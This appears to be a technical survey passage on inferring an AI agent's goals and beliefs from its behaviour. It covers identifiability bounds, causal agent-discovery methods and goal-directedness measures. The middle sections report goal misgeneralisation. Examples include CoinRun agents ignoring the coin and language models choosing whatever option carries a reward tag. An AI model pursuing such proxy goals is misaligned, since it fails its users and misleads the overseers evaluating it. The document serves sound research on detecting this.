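The left side is the lowest utility the agent could expect from a. Fixing Z makes no difference in cases where Z would have been z anyway, so the agent's expectations in those cases must match the data. The data don't limit its expectations in the other cases, where the most pessimistic model gives a utility of 0. The right side is the highest utility the agent could expect from b, with a utility of 1 in all the other cases. The observer can rule out b only if the left side is greater than the right.

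If the agent first sees some context c, such as a patient's age, the condition becomes

P_a(c, z) · E_a[Y | c, z] / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) > (P_b(c, z) · E_b[Y | c, z] + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

The denominators allow for models in which all the cases that the data leave open end up in context c.

### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, d = 0 and d = 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The variable Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is good. Patients come in five equally common types, and the system cannot see which type it is treating. We want to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Each pair of numbers below gives the outcome under d = 0 and then under d = 1.

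| Patient type | Z without the second drug | Outcomes without it (both models) | Outcomes with it, model A | Outcomes with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, d = 1 has the higher expected value under both models. With it, the models still make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good, but different predictions for the other three types. A system with model A will choose d = 1, which has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for d = 0. A system with model B will choose d = 0, which has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for d = 1. Nobody could tell which model a system has from records of how it treated patients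 without the second drug.

The theorem confirms that the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The system could expect between 0.4 and 1 from d = 1, and between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from d = 0. The advantage of d = 1 over d = 0 can therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without the observed behaviour, the range would be −1 to 1, but even the narrower range includes both positive and negative values. Predictions are safest for changes that bring about something already common. For example, if more than two-thirds of patients had had good blood pressure to begin with, and the averages among them had been the same, the observer could have ruled out d = 0.

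### Relaxing the assumptions

Few observers know this much about a real system, so Bellot and colleagues relax their assumptions one at a time. The table shows the smallest advantage that the system could assign to each treatment over the other. A positive number would rule out the system choosing the other treatment.

| Situation | Smallest advantage of d = 1 | Smallest advantage of d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
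| Z fixed at 1, beliefs exactly right where observed | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z = 1 becomes more common, rising from 40% to 90% of patients, and the cause is unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| The system knows only that something about Z has changed | −1 | −1 |

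The fourth row is a cautious bound, and the true limits may be less extreme. The last row holds for any system and any amount of data. If nobody specifies the change, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out. An agent that only roughly maximises utility is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a decision only if an alternative beats it by some margin.

The bounds become tighter if the observer has also watched the agent in environments where someone fixed some of the variables, much as a second discount factor helped to identify a reward. They also tighten if the observer knows part of the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is taken into account.

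An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs, even if its environment stays the same. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been worth as much had that person belonged to a different group, and nobody observes that alternative. Suppose members of one group get an average utility of 0.7 from a decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent may believe they would have got anything from 0 to 1 as members of the other group. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that an agent considers its decision unfair, or nearly fair.

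Beliefs about harm are only slightly easier to infer. Here, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better under the default treatment. If 60% of patients recover under the new treatment and 40% under the default, the agent may believe that the new treatment harms nobody, or that it harms all of the 40% who don't recover under it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The proxy row of the table assumes a known link between the proxy and the intended goal. Without one, the observer can infer nothing about new situations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, object that a trained agent may have a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training. For example, an engineer might train an agent to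 say whether code is correct, and label every training example accurately. The agent could learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. The two labels differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, the method may return an agent that pursues the different goal elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions and shows only that such an outcome is possible. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, so experiments are needed to find out which goal an agent's behaviour will fit.

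In the best-known experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The researchers then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

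Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that acts incompetently has not shown any goal. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's moves were if it was heading for some square of a grid and if it was following a fixed rule with no goal. They started by treating the two explanations as equally likely. The probability that the agent was heading for a square came out at 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

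Moving the coin ruled out the intended goal of reaching it, but left several others. For example, the agents might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through, which fits the goal of moving right better than that of reaching the wall. However, the part of the same agent's network that estimates future reward fitted the goal of reaching the wall better, because its estimates were highest just before the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

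An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also tested their company's proprietary algorithm, which examined unrewarded footage of the new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. The footage did not determine which reward to use, so a person chose, and the retrained agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

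### How many telling cases training needs

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the goals predict different behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to reach coins placed anywhere in the level.

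Including a few training levels that distinguish the two goals does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may therefore produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found such failures in three maze tasks. In two of them, standard training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

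They also tried training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more training on those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In the corner task, the practical versions they tested worked when only 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels. The best version worked in all three tasks at every proportion above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available outside such mazes. One version that had to estimate this score did worse than standard training in the hardest task. All of these methods need a correct reward in the rare levels and some way to find those levels.

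### The same ambiguity in language models

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option, so answering the question and following the tag gave the same result. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 97–100% of cases, compared with 12–16% for models trained without tags. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect. With no tags, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that they followed the tag when it was present.

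"Follow the reward tag" does not describe these models completely either. When one option carried the tag "(Correct answer)" and another the reward tag, one of the models followed the reward tag only 14% of the time. That model might be better described as following whatever looks like the best sign of the right answer. Jia and Wu caution that dependence on a tag does not by itself show that a model has internalised a goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a related case in which the reward was correct but coincided with the position of the answer. The resulting shift in the models' choices carried over to data outside their training.

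A model's earlier training can affect which goal its later behaviour fits. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which ship to send on a trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second group chose profit 92% of the time.

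These preferences were fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained models then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained models chose profit 46% of the time. The charter-trained models' compliance now also fell as the rules became more expensive to follow, so a trade-off between the two goals described them better than either goal alone. In conversation, however, they recalled the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as much as the models that had seen no conflicting examples.

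## Detecting agents in causal models

Researchers moved the coin in CoinRun after training, so the agents could not learn from the change. A different experiment would let the agents learn that the coin had moved and check whether their policy changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent, proposing that it is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently.

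"Discovering Agents" contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. An observer who considers only what the rock does can describe it as trying to stop the water, just as an observer can find a goal for any deterministic policy. The paper's criterion depends on how the policy would have changed under different conditions, which no description of the actual policy reveals, so it rules out describing the rock this way.

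### The mouse as a causal network

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. D is its choice of left or right, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse cannot see it.

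A causal Bayesian network represents this with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, D → X → U, and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If the mouse chooses a side at random, seeing it on the left raises the probability that it chose left from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability stays at 0.5 if someone puts the mouse on the left, because its position then gives no information about its choice.

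A causal influence diagram has the same arrows, but it also sorts the variables into decisions, utilities and chance variables. It gives no probabilities for a decision, because the agent may choose any policy. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the mouse's diagram, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. Researchers use such diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence, but they often assume the labels. The labels can't be determined from the arrows alone, because a stone that rolls off one side of a roof (D), lands somewhere (X) and may break a flowerpot (U) also has the network D → X → U.

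### Adding variables for mechanisms

To find the labels by experiment, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which represents how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A mechanised causal graph shows arrows between mechanisms as well as between ordinary variables. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not affect one another. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in high countries as in low ones. This assumption fails for agents, because their policies respond to other mechanisms.

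Suppose the mouse runs the same grid many times and learns only between runs. If an experimenter changes the ice for all later runs and waits for the mouse to finish relearning, that is an intervention on a mechanism. Dragging the mouse sideways during a single run is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and it comes too late for the mouse to adapt. Moving the coin after training was the same kind of intervention, since it also came too late for adaptation.

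The discovery procedure has four steps:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V, stop W from affecting anything further along. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means.
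3. For the same arrow, stop V from affecting anything. If V's mechanism no longer responds, it was responding because of V's effects. An arrow that passes both tests is "terminal".
4. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility. Label the remaining variables chance. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the mouse's ice or cheese.

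| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

The mouse's policy responds to both mechanisms, so an arrow runs from each mechanism to the policy. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese passes the test in step 2 automatically because U affects no later variable. It also passes the test in step 3, because if the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice, the mouse has no reason to care where the cheese usually is. The procedure therefore labels D a decision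 and U a utility, and leaves X as a chance variable.

In the stone example, the experimenter can move the flowerpots, or fit a chute so that anything rolling off the left side of the roof ends up on the right. After either change, the stone still rolls off each side as often as before. No mechanism responds to any other, so there are no terminal arrows, and the output is the plain causal network.

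### What the experiments determine

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions:

- after every intervention, each agent chooses the best policy for itself, given the policies of the others;
- agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policies without a reason;
- only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows;
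- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way;
- each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another and separate from those of other agents.

The last assumption excludes some realistic cases. If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, the procedure merges them into a single agent. If an agent can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy, the procedure does not detect the first agent.

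The assumption about choosing the best policy also requires agents to know about each intervention. A mouse that doesn't notice the change in the ice will keep its old policy, so it will look the same as the stone on this test. The experimenter therefore has to make sure the agent's beliefs are right before drawing conclusions about its goal.

Given the variables and the mechanism labels, the diagram is unique. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the journal version, states the condition as "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". But the diagram doesn't fully specify a goal. A mouse that avoids cheese would also change its choice when someone changed the ice or the cheese, so getting the cheese would still be identified as the utility variable. The direction of the changes would reveal the aversion only if we assume the mouse is rational, because an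 anti-rational mouse that likes cheese would change its choices in exactly the same way.

### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this criterion the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training. The 0.8 mouse-program is not an agent by itself, even though it responds to where the cheese is. If someone swapped its controls, it would walk away from the cheese four times out of five and never correct the error.

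In the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different environment, so the reflex gets its agency from evolution, just as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He was interested in distinguishing "proper agents", which can adapt without another round of evolution, design or training, but said his ideas were only half-developed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on Kenton and colleagues' but also requires the system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes, which a reflex presumably cannot do.

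Including the creation process can change which goal the observer finds. If the CoinRun researchers had put the coin somewhere else during training, the trained agents would probably have gone there, so the training process adapts to the coin's position. But when the coin was moved after training, the finished policy ran past it. An observer who applied the criterion to training and policy together would conclude that the system pursues the coin, and would wrongly predict what the finished policy does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them, but to find a finished policy's goal this way, the observer has to intervene after training.

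Language models are harder to classify. A model with fixed weights may stop pressing a button after reading that the button now deletes files instead of saving them. Its policy has adapted if "policy" means how it acts for the rest of the conversation, but not if it means the whole rule that links histories to actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues lean towards the first reading in their post *Agency from a Causal Perspective*. They use Dennett's four grades of agent, which adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They place language models in the last grade, partly because the models can learn from a prompt.

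### Labels supplied by hand

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. They draw essentially the same mouse-and-cheese model with and without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Carey similarly objected that applying the procedure to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy, and he doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents but doesn't provide a practical way to do it.

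Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives it from a repeated game. In each round, a program chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, which depend on the rule that assigns rewards to options. Removing the first round's choice and reward from the graph turns the rule's indirect influence on the later policy into a direct arrow. Merging the two rounds then leaves one policy, one reward rule and an arrow from the rule to the policy. The mechanisms are what carries over between rounds, and the ordinary variables, such as the choice and reward, are generated anew in each round.

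*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this idea into a general method. It starts from a model of the learning process over time and derives a second model of the system after learning has settled. Under certain conditions, the second model can be read as a description of goal-directed behaviour. This answers the objection fairly well for systems that learn by repetition, but less well for a finished policy, which has no later rounds of learning to examine.

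MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is only yes or no, whereas Dennett saw differences of degree. They propose a graded measure instead. *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, which shares several authors with both papers, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. Researchers could measure how fast a system adapts, how much its performance recovers, and how many kinds of change it can handle. The post leaves open how to combine these measures.

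Drawing the mechanisms can expose mistakes even without a practical test. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, and concluded from its influence diagram that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, then a change in how recommendations alter people's opinions will change the predicted clicks, and with them the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this dependence, while the ordinary diagram is the same whether or not it exists.

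### Different variables, different agents

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which variables the model includes. Their example has variables for a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct.

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
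| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These descriptions are compatible. When the model omits the blueprint, the designer's choice becomes part of the thermometer's mechanism. When it omits correctness, the thermometer becomes the furthest-downstream variable that the designer cares about.

The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In actor-critic learning, a program called the critic estimates the reward for each action, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents: the actor, which pursues a high rating from the critic, and the critic, which pursues accuracy. A coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward. Both are correct, but a third model, in which only the critic is an agent, is wrong and would lead an analyst to conclude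 that the system is not trying to influence its reward. In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that merging variables would not affect whether a model contains any agents, but had no results showing this. Leaving variables out can affect it, because a model of the mouse that includes neither its position nor the cheese contains nothing for its policy to respond to.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency is relative to a frame, meaning a set of prior choices by the observer. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs, and they argue that each condition requires a choice:

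- **Boundary:** a person using a stick can be one system with the stick or separate from it.
- **Source of action:** here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for dismissing such goals.
- **Adaptation:** a policy that always gives the same action for the same input can count as adaptive, because its actions vary, or as fixed, because the rule does not.

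Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, require that an experimenter can say exactly how to measure and change each variable. The faulty actor-critic model also shows that some descriptions are wrong.

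*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a feature can be relative to a frame and still be objective, since two observers who choose the same variables and run the same experiments should get the same diagram. The paper proposes instead that agency arises only in the highest of three classes of information processing. This proposal concerns how information from the environment reaches a system's internal states, so someone still has to decide where the system ends.

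Other researchers give the observer a larger role. Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer supplies the goal. It may be a designer's specification for a robot, or a biologist's stand-in for a hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history, and another observer might attribute a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any measure captures only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, two mice compete for the same cheese, and one walks away. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, but a model that treats the other mouse as random background cannot represent the bluff.

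That example also suggests a way to choose between frames, since a model with both mice could predict behaviour that the simpler model would not. Abel and colleagues mention a similar principle, which they trace to Dennett, of choosing the frame in which treating the system as an agent is most useful for predicting or explaining its behaviour.

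## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett holds that treating a system as an agent is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. Several researchers have tried to measure how much it helps, though Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still asks mathematicians for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in AI systems. The usual method is to calculate how probable a program's actions would be if it were pursuing a given goal, then compare this with their probability under another explanation. The result depends on which explanation is chosen for comparison and which goals the observer allows.

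### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well goals and mechanisms predict a system's behaviour. A "device" description gives the system's outputs directly in terms of its inputs, while an "agent" description gives a function that the outputs maximise. Every system can be described in both ways. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the target" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the target". The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead, and "its goal is to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

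The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Let M(agent) be the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and let M(device) be the same average over devices. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

Averaging over a family of devices penalises flexibility. For almost any behaviour, a large family will contain a device that fits it, but that device gets only a small share of the weight.

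To test the formula, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents head for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from slips at an unknown rate. A device's move depends on the previous move and the kind of square in front. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. Devices can also slip. The middle columns of the table give negative log-probabilities. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

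| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | About 4 in a billion |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 0.99999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device would seldom get there. A weakness of the method is that its formula assumes one of the two explanations is right. After the random walk, the observer is therefore 92% confident that the triangle is a device, even though guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

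The verdict can also depend on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 and devices scored 64.5, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agents' score improved to 30.3, so the triangle looked like an agent.

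Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. This version can favour agents only slightly, because a short program can take a goal and compute the best actions, so a device description of an agent is never much longer than the agent description. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but everything may then start to look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions isn't penalised for being slow. The researchers suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the probability of something being an agent is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

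### A score relative to chance

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a goal's predictions with pure chance instead of with a mechanism's predictions. It starts from a causal model in which the observer has picked out some variables as decisions and proposed a utility function U.

A prediction from U has to allow for agents that pursue it badly. For each achievable expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how well it does. They measure randomness by entropy, which for a single choice is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. The 0.8 mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, and so does a mouse that always reaches cheese on the right but reaches cheese on the left only 60% of the time. The 0.8 mouse's entropy is 0.50, while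 the second mouse's averages 0.34. No policy with an expected utility of 0.6 is more random than the 0.8 mouse's, so that policy represents this level of competence.

The resulting collection is the maximum entropy policy set for U. It ranges from the worst possible performance, through random choice, to the best. The score of a policy π is the accuracy of the best prediction in this set, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

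MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(action | inputs) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here π′ is any policy in the set, k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and the expectation is taken under the program's actual policy π.

For a single decision, every policy in the set has the Boltzmann form, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). With utilities of +1 and −1, the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

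exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

This equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected log-probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β and an expected log-probability of 0, so the score is 0.69.

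| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

These numbers measure the evidence for the goal over chance. Each run with the 0.8 mouse adds an average of 0.19 to the natural logarithm of the odds, so ten runs typically multiply the odds by about 7.

Letting β vary also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the observer fixed β at 1, the mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.57 with utilities of ±1 and 0.68 with utilities of ±2. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction unchanged.

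The table is symmetrical because a utility function and its negative always score the same when the policy set includes agents that do worse than chance, as it does here. Suppose the observer proposes that the 0.8 mouse hates cheese, with utilities of −1 for getting it and +1 for missing it. The mouse's expected utility is now −0.6, and the most random policy with that expected utility is again to approach the cheese 80% of the time. The best β becomes −ln 2, and the score is still 0.19.

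MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that they are measuring how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently getting it. They also offer a variant that makes the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. The 0.8 mouse then scores 0.19 for liking cheese and −0.19 for hating it. This variant excludes anti-rational planners by assumption, without extracting any more information from the behaviour.

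### Finding the best prediction

When a program makes many decisions, the policies in the set are those of maximum-causal-entropy agents, and again only β varies. The algorithm for a known utility function starts with a guess at β and works backwards from the last step. The value Q of a final action is its expected utility. The value of an earlier action is

Q = E[ utility now + (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ′) ]

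where the sum covers the values Q′ of the next step's actions. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best next action. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ).

The algorithm then raises β if the program's expected utility is higher than the predicted policy's, and lowers β if it is lower. If β starts at 0, the predicted mouse moves at random and has an expected utility of 0, while the real mouse has 0.6. Adding the difference to β gives 0.6, for which the predicted expected utility is 0.54. Repeating this step gives about 0.66, then 0.68, and β approaches ln 2. Prediction accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

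An observer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users but not know in which direction. When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest achieved by any utility function in a chosen class, such as the class of all functions of users' opinions. If the mouse's utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, there are only three cases to check: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

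The researchers tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one square further up with probability 0.3. It receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment, the researchers varied the size of the goal from one to four squares and scored the optimal policy for each size.

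| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward is lower when the goal is larger, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does. The best description of this agent is therefore narrower than the goal for which it is optimal. In the first row, the search found a utility function that scored lower than the actual reward, so it probably missed the best one.

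In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random instead of following the optimal policy. When it did so 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. The 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that follows the optimal policy 90% of the time. This is probably because MEG's model of behaviour makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, whereas this agent is as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score may therefore mean that the observer has the wrong model of the agent's mistakes rather than that the agent lacks the goal.

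### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Suppose a mouse stores cheese in autumn, and its behaviour affects its survival in winter only through the amount it stores. Then the mouse's score for the amount stored is at least as high as its score for survival.

The best prediction from a goal about stored cheese is at least as good as the best prediction from a goal about survival. For any utility function over survival, we can give each amount of stored cheese a utility equal to the expected utility of survival given that amount. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so both have the same maximum entropy policies. Every prediction derived from a survival goal can therefore also be derived from a goal about stored cheese.

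An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome. An agent trying to affect next week must also look as if it is trying to affect tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's state carries all of its influence on next week. But the theorem also means that, in such a case, the end can never score higher than the means, so someone who picks the highest-scoring goal may conclude that the mouse values a full larder for its own sake.

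The condition matters because agents often use different means in different circumstances. If cheese is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, a mouse that always finds it goes through each door half the time. The mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese and 0 for any goal about which door it uses.

### Measuring goal-directedness without naming the goal

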